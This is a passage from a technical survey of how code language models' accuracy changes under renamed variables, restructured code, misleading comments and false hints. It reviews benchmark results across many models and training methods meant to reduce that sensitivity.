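Among the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity went with a larger drop in success. The rank correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and three of the four were significant. This weakly supports the memorization explanation. A model may find code predictable because it is conventional, even if it has never seen it. Familiar bugs may also be easier, so the success rate starts higher and has more room to fall. For three models, the losses grew again in the least familiar fifth of the bugs, so memorization can't be the only cause.

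De Koning and colleagues report that renaming rarely hurt by itself but worsened the effect of structural changes. For Claude and GPT-4o, the most harmful change was turning an `else if` chain into nested `if` statements. The effect size is the chance that a result on altered code beats one on the original, where 0.5 means no difference. For Claude, it was 0.41 for nesting both with and without renamed parameters, which gives little sign that renaming made nesting more harmful.

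The evidence for an interaction comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, where renaming parameters had a significant effect only when combined with another change. Nine transformations allow 129 combinations of up to three, so about six per model could look significant by chance. Gemma, the only model that renaming harmed by itself, had six significant results. De Koning and colleagues' conclusion that renaming was particularly harmful for Claude contradicts their own results.

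The weak effect of renaming on these models is compatible with its strong effect in SchrodingerRepo. Replacing `total` with a synonym such as `result` keeps most of the meaning, and these models received the faulty function directly. The agents in SchrodingerRepo had to find it in a repository where nearly every project name had changed.

### Other ways to detect memory

Some researchers measure memorization without new tasks by testing how sensitive models are to rewritten inputs. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight open code models increasingly altered inputs and measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. For repair, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks, so they suggest that models may have learned general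 repair skills from Defects4J rather than memorized it.

De Koning and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the same benchmark. They disagree partly because sensitivity has several possible causes. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, and that a model could still recall a program after small edits if the training data contained many copies of it. The most sensitive repair benchmark in their study, ConDefects, was built to avoid data leakage, so its high sensitivity is hard to explain by memorization.

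Another approach keeps the familiar text but changes the required behaviour. For example, a tester could take a well-known problem that asks for the sum of a list and ask for the sum of all but the last number. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) builds such problems automatically. A model whose code still returns the full sum may have fallen back on the familiar solution, but it may also have misread the problem. A tester should therefore make the same kind of change to newly written problems and compare the error rates.

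Comparing a model's patch with the official one can detect verbatim recall. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.08 to 0.16 for successful refactoring patches by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A copied patch would score close to 1, so the models probably did not succeed by copying, but a model could still remember which file to edit or how the fix works.

Blocking internet access during a test doesn't prevent a model from reproducing solutions from its training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) grades patches in a clean environment and stops agents from retrieving solutions during the test, but its public fixes predate the models it evaluates. A tester who needs new tasks for the two-by-two control must therefore check when each fix became public, as well as when the benchmark was released.

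## Larger models and models trained to reason

Newer models are often larger, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Both changes tend to raise benchmark scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller robustness drop. A model that falls from 90% to 80% on altered programs is more accurate than one that falls from 40% to 35%, but it loses twice as many points. Early evidence suggested that size could even make models depend more on familiar names.

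### Swapped built-in functions

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the first line below, `len` creates a range and `range` measures length:

```python
len, range = range, len

def sum_list(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the numbers."""
    total = 0
    for i in len(range(numbers)):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

This version still returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]`. With the usual `range(len(numbers))`, it would stop with an error.

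Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 problems of this kind from functions in public repositories. Each prompt contained a swap of two built-ins, along with the function's first line and docstring. They compared the probability a model assigned to the original body with the probability it assigned to a body where the two built-ins were exchanged to match the swap.

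Every model preferred the original body on every problem, so accuracy was zero at every size. The preference grew stronger with size in three families of general text models (OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT), where the correlation between the logarithms of size and loss was 0.94 to 0.97. The CodeGen code models and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. The larger of two Codex models did slightly better than the smaller, but two models are too few to show a trend.

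Memorization may explain part of the pattern. The wrong option was always the real body of a function from a repository with at least 100 stars, and larger models are more likely to have memorized such code. Testing on newly written functions would have ruled out this explanation.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to four chat models and asked which was correct. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these models were consistently following the usual meanings of the names.

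In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues found a similar effect outside code. They gave models written rules that contradict common associations, such as "Lava is Safe", and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Both tests require a model to override something it has learned, and a larger model may have learned it more firmly. Most semantics-preserving transformations are less demanding because they don't change what the programming language's own words mean.

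### Size, and two ways to measure a loss

CodeCrash, the benchmark of misleading text and structural changes described earlier, gives a broader comparison by size. Lam and colleagues report that larger models are more robust in every family except Gemini. They measure losses relative to each model's score on unchanged code, which makes the same drop in points look larger for a weaker model, so the table also gives the average losses in percentage points. Half of each average comes from the combined structural changes and the rest from misleading text.

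| Model | Accuracy, direct answers | Relative loss | Loss in points | Loss in points, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 22.9% | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 20.0% | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 15.5% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | 37.9% | 16.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | 30.4% | 14.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | 23.5% | 14.1 | 12.9 |
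| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 23.2% | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 28.0% | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 18.1% | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.7% | 26.6% | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 19.7% | 14.3 | 5.9 |

Measured in percentage points, the trend disappears for Llama models answering directly and is modest for the other families. Llama 3.1 405B has 50 times as many parameters as the 8B model but loses a percentage point more. It still answers about 50% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 27% for the 8B model, so it is the better choice of the two for messy code.

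Step-by-step answers helped the strongest models most. They cut GPT-4o's accuracy loss by more than two-thirds but didn't reduce the loss for any of the three Llama 3.1 models, though all three became more accurate overall. Later training made a clearer difference than size did. Llama 3.3 70B lost 6.7 points when it worked step by step, half as much as Llama 3.1 70B, an older model of the same size.

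### Fourteen models on CRUXEval

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval, including three pairs that isolate the effect of reasoning training. Each pair consists of an existing small model and the "distilled" version DeepSeek made by training that model on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model.

For the structural variants, Spiess and colleagues swapped operands and branches, converted loops and inserted dead code. For renaming, they drew names from 50 popular Python projects, favouring the most common ones, so the new names looked ordinary but were unrelated to the program. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original programs and its drop in percentage points; a negative drop is a gain.

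| Model | Accuracy, original | Drop, structural rewriting | Drop, renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.25% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Its R1 distillation | 40.00% | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.00% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Its R1 distillation | 62.63% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Its R1 distillation | 66.13% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 22.8 | 23.5 |
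| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original programs by 26 to 28 points but barely changed how much accuracy the models lost when the programs were transformed. The average loss fell from 2.6 to 2.1 points under structural rewriting and rose from 2.3 to 3.5 points under renaming. Both losses shrank relative to accuracy.

Training models to reason about code didn't prevent losses either. NVIDIA trained its two Nemotron models this way, and they lost 10 and 11 points under structural rewriting, more than any other open model in the study. They lost only about 2 points each under renaming, so the larger losses came mainly from the unfamiliar structure or the extra work it created.

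Gemini 3 Pro did best on both kinds of variant, and its small loss under renaming wasn't statistically significant. But when accuracy is near 100%, a drop of a few points can mean a large relative increase in errors. Gemini's error rate rose more than fivefold under structural rewriting, from 0.8% to 4.2%.

### Why GPT-5.2 fell by 23 points

GPT-5.2 lost 23 points under each kind of change, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano lost 9 and 3. Other results in the same study make it doubtful that GPT-5.2's drop is strong evidence of brittleness in a leading model.

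Spiess and colleagues also tested the unchanged programs on altered inputs. These aren't variants in the usual sense, because each new input has its own correct answer. They then reran the tests on the original and new inputs with a different prompt, which told models to track types and values carefully and to report any exception (a runtime error) the code would raise. The first four rows below cover 684 programs, and the last two use the altered versions of CRUXEval from the previous table.

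| Code | Inputs | Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 99.12% | 96.78% | 99.10% |
| Original | New | Original | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| Original | Original | Changed | 76.17% | 97.08% | 99.42% |
| Original | New | Changed | 75.98% | 96.87% | 99.33% |
| Rewritten | Original | Original | 76.40% | 87.92% | 95.79% |
| Renamed | Original | Original | 75.75% | 93.88% | 98.37% |

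GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% in five of the six conditions. The exception, and so the result that needs explaining, is its 99% on the original inputs with the original prompt. Changing the prompt lowered that score to 76%, which closed the gap between original and new inputs. Spiess and colleagues didn't try the changed prompt on rewritten or renamed code, but the scores there were already close to 76% with the original prompt.

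Benchmark recall is one possible explanation, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, well after CRUXEval's release. Recall would explain lower scores when either the code or the input changed. But GPT-5.2 still lost 23 points when the prompt changed and the functions and inputs stayed the same. Recall can explain that loss only if it depended on the exact wording of the public prompt.

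The wording of the prompt certainly affects GPT-5.2's results. When programs raised an exception, GPT-5.2 identified it in 15% of cases with the original prompt and 81% when the prompt mentioned exceptions. The changed prompt also led it to wrongly predict an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, but that is far too few to explain its 23-point loss on the original inputs. The same change lowered its score on new inputs by less than 4 points, so a general effect of the new wording can't explain why its score fell so much more on the original inputs.

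The third possible explanation is the run settings. Spiess and colleagues used each commercial model's default configuration. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists that model's default reasoning effort as "none", so it answers without a separate reasoning stage. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page lists medium effort as the default for models before GPT-5.1, so GPT-5 Nano probably reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 probably didn't. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be more robust because OpenAI compressed it in a way that reduces overfitting, but the difference in default effort is a simpler explanation.

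OpenAI also advises developers who use the "none" setting to ask the model to think or outline its steps. The CRUXEval prompt instead forbids any extra information in the output. A score of about 76% is plausible under these conditions, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 71% on unaltered CRUXEval programs when CodeCrash tested them with prompts for direct answers.

The pattern of GPT-5.2's errors also suggests a limit on what it can work out without writing anything down. It answered correctly on every new input for 56% of the programs, compared with about 10% if its errors had been spread evenly. Some programs were apparently easy for it, while others were consistently hard.

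A score of 99% is very high for a model that doesn't reason first. The original questions may have been run with different settings from the rest, though the paper reports no change of settings. There is slight evidence that Spiess and colleagues at least scored them differently. A model that answers each of CRUXEval's 800 questions once can score 99.25% but not 99.24%. All three commercial models have original scores that are impossible with 800 questions, while their scores on renamed programs are possible. However, a few missing questions couldn't cause a 23-point gap.

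Different settings would explain all six GPT-5.2 results. The main alternative explanation is recall that depends on the exact prompt. A tester could distinguish between the two by running the original and altered programs in random order with the same prompt, first with reasoning effort set to "none" and then at medium. Until someone does this, the 23-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of names or code structure, and almost no evidence about how GPT-5.2 performs when it reasons.

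### Why tracing should help

A model that answers directly has to get from the program's text to a result without writing down any intermediate values. Names and comments can easily influence such an answer because they suggest what kind of result to expect. A written trace divides the problem into smaller steps that depend mostly on one line of code and the values already recorded. For the misleading `find_max` function on `[3, 9, 2]`, the trace would be:

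| Step | Code | Value of `largest` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `largest = 0` | 0 |
| First number | `largest + numbers[0]` | 3 |
| Second number | `largest + numbers[1]` | 12 |
| Third number | `largest + numbers[2]` | 14 |

Once the model has written 3, the next step is to add 9, whatever the variable's name. An answer of 9 would then contradict the steps it has already written.

This only helps if the model reads the structure correctly. In one CodeCrash example, DeepSeek-V3 had to trace a function whose original version adds one letter at a time to a string and searches for that string in the input. The altered version had an extra inner loop that never ran. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified the loop as dead but placed the line that adds the letter inside it, although that line came after the loop, so the string stayed empty in its trace. The model then made a second mistake about where Python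 finds an empty string, and answered 0 instead of 2.

Traces also become less reliable as they get longer. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as whether to continue a loop or enter a branch. The 14 models averaged 59% accuracy on programs with at most one decision and 34% on programs with more than 27, although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on programs with more decisions. A rewrite that adds conditions or loop steps can therefore cause errors even in a model that ignores names and comments.

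A reasoning trace can also fail at the very end, when the model has the right value but a comment in the code gives a different one. The reasoning models in CodeCrash differ considerably in this respect.

### Reasoning models and false hints

Lam and colleagues tested three models trained to reason before answering: OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The table shows drops in percentage points on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench combined, with gains as negative numbers. The last row is the average for the 17 ordinary models when they worked step by step.

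| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Structural changes | False comments | False printed messages | False hint about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 98% | 1.3 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99% | 0.0 | 4.3 | −0.3 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary models | 78% | 10.7 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

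The combined structural changes lowered ordinary models' accuracy by about 11 points but had almost no effect on these three models. They did much better than the distilled models did on CRUXEval, so models trained to reason can have both high accuracy and small drops. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, though, because the three models also differ from the 17 ordinary ones in size, age and how long their answers could be. Ordinary models had at most 2,000 tokens for their steps, while o3-mini had up to 20,000.

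False hints are the exception. They lowered o3-mini's accuracy much more than the ordinary models', and more reasoning effort made the drop larger. On the LiveCodeBench questions, it was 19.6 points at low effort and 28.4 at high effort. With generic false comments, more effort instead roughly halved the drop on the same questions, from 12.3 to 5.6 points.

The 20,000-token limit cannot explain the whole drop in o3-mini's accuracy at high effort. Some responses reached the limit, and an unfinished response would probably count as wrong, but responses to hinted LiveCodeBench questions averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them can have reached it. At low effort, no response came close to the limit, and the drop was still large. More likely, o3-mini treated a comment such as "The return value is 12" as reliable information about the question. Extra reasoning would then give it more chances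 to justify the stated answer.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B usually rejected the false hints, but they reasoned at much greater length, which accuracy scores don't measure. On LiveCodeBench, a false hint raised DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning from 906 to 2,597 tokens and QwQ-32B's from 1,518 to 3,713.

QwQ-32B occasionally failed to stop. One question concerned a function that returns the smallest possible sum of three numbers that appear in order in a list, with the middle one larger than the other two. If there are no such numbers, it returns −1. For `[6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]` the answer is −1, because the numbers only fall and then rise. The false hint was 12.

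QwQ-32B traced the function correctly and got −1, then checked its work and got −1 again. It then brought up the hint and questioned the result. After several more checks that all gave −1, it looked for numbers that add up to 12 and found 3, 4 and 5 in the list. It tried to explain why 12 might be right, wrote that it was confused, and repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until it ran out of tokens. Lam and colleagues call this "Reasoning Collapse".

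They also counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" during this response, and the running total fitted a quadratic curve almost perfectly. Running totals are smooth by construction and often fit simple curves well, so the close fit is less striking than it sounds. It also comes from a single response.

The collapse happened on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, and QwQ-32B's accuracy on hinted questions fell by only about 1 point. The failure is rare but expensive for anyone who pays by the token. A token limit would cap the cost, and a tester should report how many responses reach it, because running out of tokens is a different failure from giving a confident wrong answer.

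### The newest models

OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding work (*Using GPT-6.2*). Neither CodeCrash nor the study by Spiess and colleagues includes a model released since mid-2026, so their results can't show how much semantics-preserving changes affect output prediction by the current leading models.

In the more recent fault-finding test by Daxerer and colleagues, described earlier, altering the programs lowered the scores of models without tools by at most 1.5 points. This is encouraging, but the original programs were very easy for all three models, and even Luna 6's small drop nearly doubled its error rate. Tests on harder programs would show whether the newest models are less sensitive to these changes or whether the questions were too easy.

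## Training and preprocessing to reduce sensitivity

A team that has to use a brittle model can change the programs before giving them to the model, or change the model itself. Preprocessing takes almost no compute, fine-tuning takes more, and some methods require training a new model from scratch. Most of the training results from before 2025 come from small networks built for one task, so they show how each method works but not how much it would help a current model.

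### Normalizing the input

A normalizer rewrites every program into a standard form. It might reformat the code, delete the comments and replace names with placeholders in order of appearance. Given `sum_list` and its misleading version `find_max`, it produces the same text twice, so the model has no way to treat them differently. If $n$ is the normalizer and $x'$ is a variant of $x$, then for a model $M$ that always gives the same answer to the same text,

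$$n(x)=n(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad M(n(x))=M(n(x'))$$

None of the training methods below gives a guarantee this strong for the whole program. But the guarantee covers only the features that the tool normalizes, and normalizing one feature can make another kind of change more disruptive. If someone swaps the first two statements of `sum_list`, the placeholders change too:

```python
# Original order
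var1 = 0
var2 = len(var0)

# Swapped order
var1 = len(var0)
var2 = 0
```

The running total is now `var2` instead of `var1` in the rest of the function, so swapping two lines has also renamed it.

Normalizing also discards true information. Let $S$ be a program's structure, $N$ its names and $Y$ the right answer to a question about it. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information lost by removing the names is

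$$I(Y;S,N)-I(Y;S)=I(Y;N\mid S)$$

Removing names from code loses no useful information for output prediction, but it usually does for summarization, search and repair, where names are evidence of what the programmer intended. Any preprocessing or training method that makes a model completely ignore names loses the same information.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often names are misleading. If $A$ is accuracy under each naming condition, normalizing helps on average when the share of programs with misleading names exceeds

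$$p^*=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{neutral}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{misleading}}}$$

Based on the Face/Off scores for matching code to descriptions, this share is about 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama 3 70B. Few ordinary projects have so many misleading names, and most careless names are less misleading than those in that test. Normalizing names therefore makes sense for suspicious code or for output prediction, but probably not for everyday search. Shen and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that anonymous renaming is a general safeguard.

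Deleting comments can offer a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme tested six small models that classify C functions as vulnerable or safe. Removing comments lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less. Adding code from the training set as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, and a tool that strips comments would undo that change completely. Stripping comments would not help with two of the other most harmful changes, which reordered a function's parameters and added a call to an extra function.

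A team that doesn't want to lose the names can run the model on both the original and the normalized program. If the two answers differ, the case needs a test or a human reader, because the disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. Running both doubles the number of model calls.

### Asking the model to discount names

Shen and colleagues also tried to solve the problem with prompts. In one prompt, they included examples of renamed programs with correct answers. In another, they warned the model that names might have been altered and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. A third prompt combined the two.

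The prompts barely changed the scores for code with its original names, and several scores under misleading names improved. None of the prompts closed the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the best score under misleading names was still below the score for code that arrived with neutral names. If the models had renamed everything and relied only on the renamed code, the two scores should have been about the same. Renaming the code with an ordinary tool would give the neutral score by construction, so it is safer than asking the model to do it.

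### Fine-tuning on variants

Data augmentation adds altered copies of programs to the training data, with the same correct answers as the originals. This is meant to teach the model to ignore features that change while the answer stays the same.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to summarize code, using the original programs, the same programs with neutral names, or an equal mix of the two. The scores are again ROUGE-L, which is a weak measure of understanding but allows a comparison between training sets.

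| Model | Names in training | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names | Gap, original to misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 | 9.7 |
| CodeBERT | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 | 4.7 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 | 11.0 |
| CodeT5 | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 | 5.9 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 | 10.3 |
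| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 | 8.2 |

Training only on neutral names roughly halved the gap but lowered scores on the original code by 1 to 2 points. Mixed training avoided most of that drop and helped just as much when names were neutral, but it gained less than a point when names were misleading. This is plausibly because a model trained on both kinds of code learns to do without names when they are placeholders but to rely on them when they are real words, as misleading names are.

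Shen and colleagues did not train on misleading names, because names from randomly chosen programs follow no stable pattern. They used these methods to test how persistent the models' reliance on names is, and don't claim that every remedy would fail.

Risse and Böhme tested whether training on one kind of change protects a model against another. They used 11 transformations, including renaming and adding comments, unexecuted code or whitespace. For each one, they transformed the training functions, then tested the model on functions altered in the same way or a different way. The table gives average changes in score for the six models, in points out of 100, compared with training and testing on unaltered code. VulDeePecker is a second collection of vulnerable and safe C and C++ code.

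| Training functions | Test functions | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Altered | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Altered | Altered in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Altered | Altered in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the transformation used in testing recovered about two-thirds of the performance loss on average, while training on a different one recovered none. A large gain on transformations seen in training can therefore come from a model that has only learned to ignore those edits.

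The further decline in the last row is harder to interpret because Risse and Böhme transformed every training function, so those models never saw unaltered code during fine-tuning. Ordinary augmentation keeps the originals, which might prevent some of the decline. The scores also come from whichever of ten passes through the training data did best on the test set, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

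The models recovered part of their lost performance on Devign when each training function received one random transformation, drawn from all except the one used in the test. Some transformations are closely related, though. Two of them add comments, for example, so leaving one out of training doesn't make it entirely new to the model.

### Training against an adversary

Random variants may be too easy to teach a model much. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful variant of each program and trains on that one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the objective as

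$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{q\in Q^k}L(w,q(x),y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a program with correct answer $y$, $w$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is its error. $Q^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ transformations, including the names or strings they insert. The inner step finds the sequence $q$ that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and the search then repeats against the updated model.

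A full search at every training step would be too slow, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepared all the one-step program sketches in advance and used gradients during training only to fill in the blanks. They compared this with ordinary training, with adding one random variant per program, and with choosing the worst sketch but filling its blanks at random. The F1 scores below are for naming Java methods, with and without a one-step attack.

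| Network | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| seq2seq | Random variants | 38.8 | 27.8 | 11.0 |
| seq2seq | Worst sketch, random filling | 40.0 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| seq2seq | Worst sketch, gradient filling | 40.7 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 41.4 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| code2seq | Random variants | 42.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 |
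| code2seq | Worst sketch, random filling | 42.3 | 28.1 | 14.2 |
| code2seq | Worst sketch, gradient filling | 43.6 | 31.6 | 12.0 |

Adversarial training did best for both networks and also raised their scores on unaltered code. It required more computation, which the researchers kept manageable by limiting each training set to 150,000 programs. Some of the improvement may come from more varied training data, since even random filling raised the scores on unaltered code.

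Training against single transformations also made the model more resistant to sequences of five. On the Java dataset where a five-transformation attack had reduced the ordinary seq2seq network's score to 9.8, the adversarially trained network's score fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. The longer attacks used the same eight transformations as the training, so this shows resistance to new combinations rather than to new kinds of transformation.

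Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found that adversarial training alone improved the robustness of their type-prediction models by only 0% to 7%, depending on the network. They argue that a model that reads hundreds of lines gives an attacker too many places to make changes. In one example, renaming a parameter from `hex` to `color` changed the predicted types of both the parameter and a nearby function call.

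They limited the model's input by representing each program as a graph and removing as many connections as possible without making predictions noticeably worse. To predict what type `parseInt` returns, for instance, the model might need only the function's name and the fact that it takes two arguments. Renaming those arguments then can't affect the prediction, because the model doesn't receive their names. This is a form of normalization that the system learns separately for different predictions.

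They also let the model abstain when it was uncertain, and trained further models on the remaining cases. The complete method improved robustness by 15%. Abstention reduces the number of predictions a model makes. In an illustration with 12 possible predictions, a high confidence threshold left only five. A model that never answers is perfectly robust, so a robustness score means little without the share of questions answered.

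*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui, 2021) offers another way for a model to abstain. A classifier trains on its usual examples and on unlabelled code from elsewhere, and learns to give the two groups clearly different confidence scores. It can then flag an unfamiliar program instead of assigning it to a known category. However, it may also flag a semantics-preserving variant that a robust model would have classified correctly.

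### Teaching a model that variants are alike

Contrastive learning takes place before the model learns any particular task. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called ContraCode, which trains a network to turn programs into vectors so that variants of the same program have similar vectors and different programs have dissimilar ones.

Suppose the anchor is `sum_list`, the variant is the same function with neutral names, and the unrelated program reverses a string. Let $q$, $k^+$ and $k^-$ be their vectors. The loss is

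$$-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/t)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/t)+\exp(q\cdot k^-/t)}$$

The products measure similarity, and the temperature $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the variant as the anchor's match. If the similarities are 0.8 for the variant and 0.6 for the unrelated program, and $t=0.1$, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss. ContraCode compares each anchor with more than 100,000 unrelated programs at once, which adds more terms to the denominator.

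Jain and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million JavaScript methods. A compiler tool produced up to 20 versions of each by applying randomly chosen changes such as renaming, reformatting and dead-code removal. They tested whether the vectors could identify programs that solve the same problem. The score is the chance that a matching pair has more similar vectors than a non-matching pair, so random guessing gives 50%. In the last two columns, an adversary chose among edited versions of the programs, and $N$ is the number of versions it could try.

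| Method | Unaltered code | Adversary, $N=4$ | Adversary, $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text directly | 69.6% | 31.6% | 12.1% |
| Untrained network | 72.3% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Filling in hidden tokens | 74.0% | 25.8% | 4.5% |
| ContraCode | 75.7% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| ContraCode and hidden tokens | 79.4% | 37.8% | 10.1% |

ContraCode was the only method that stayed above chance under attack. Adding the more common task of predicting hidden tokens to it gave the best result on unaltered code but removed most of its protection against attack. Predicting hidden tokens requires information about names and style, which ContraCode trains a network to ignore, so combining the two tasks trades some invariance for information.

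The test was small, with 274 programs for 33 problems, and the network had only 23 million parameters. An untrained network came within four points of ContraCode on unaltered code, which suggests that scores on unaltered code partly reflect superficial similarity. ContraCode also improved summarization and type inference by 2 to 13 percentage points over competing methods, so its vectors were still useful for tasks where names help, despite the invariance.

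A more serious danger is that the network will treat programs as alike when they differ in one important detail. A network can easily tell `sum_list` from a function that reverses a string without noticing whether the loop adds or subtracts. Because ContraCode draws its unrelated programs at random, training seldom requires such fine distinctions. One of ContraCode's 11 transformations also deletes lines, which can change behaviour. If it removed the line that adds each number, `sum_list` would always return 0, but the loss would still train the network to represent the two versions similarly.

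A better training set would include near misses, such as `sum_list` with the plus sign changed to a minus, each run to confirm that its output differs from the original's. Oza and colleagues propose fine-tuning on transformed pairs to improve performance on CETBench. Those pairs also need to include broken programs, or a model could learn to answer "equivalent" every time.

### Restoring names and natural code

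Some methods give a model altered code and train it to reconstruct the original. DOBF (2021) replaces names with placeholders, and the model learns to recover them. NatGen (2022) uses a wider range of behaviour-preserving changes to make code look unnatural, and the model learns to write the natural version. To choose between `total` and `largest` as the name of a variable updated in a loop, a model has to work out what the loop does. These tasks therefore encourage the model to use the code's structure without training it to ignore names.

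*ObscuraCoder* (2025) applied this idea on a larger scale. Its training data includes about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated programs in seven languages. Its models have 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on about 272 billion tokens, which makes this one of the most expensive options here. The paper reports substantial gains in syntactic and semantic understanding of code, and better code completion, summarization and use of libraries. It also reports that DOBF learns from fewer tokens in each program than ordinary training does, a disadvantage when data is scarce.

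Restoration mainly prepares a model for missing names. A placeholder never contradicts the code, so a model could become very good at these tasks and still rely on the name `find_max` when the function does something else. A trainer could put false names in the input and train the model to predict the true ones.

### Rewarding equivalent programs

Reinforcement learning lets a model try something and then rewards it according to the result. Code suits this method because a computer can check the result by running it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, first train a model to rewrite programs without changing what they do. The reward for a rewrite is

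$$R=\alpha\cdot[\text{it compiles}]+\beta\cdot[\text{it gives the same outputs on the tests}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. Exact copies receive no reward, because otherwise the model could easily get it by copying. In a second stage, the model learns to make requested edits. Given a request after training, it can write an equivalent version of the program before making the change.

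Li and colleagues applied this training to QwQ-32B and evaluated it on EditBench, a set of real editing requests with tests. They then altered the task descriptions, code structure and formatting, and measured consistency, the share of tasks whose test results stayed the same. The comparison model had the same total amount of training, all of it on edits.

| Model | Tasks passed, original | Tasks passed, altered | Drop in points | Consistency |
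|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 3.7 | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on edits | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 3.7 | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B with SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 3.7 | 88.9% |

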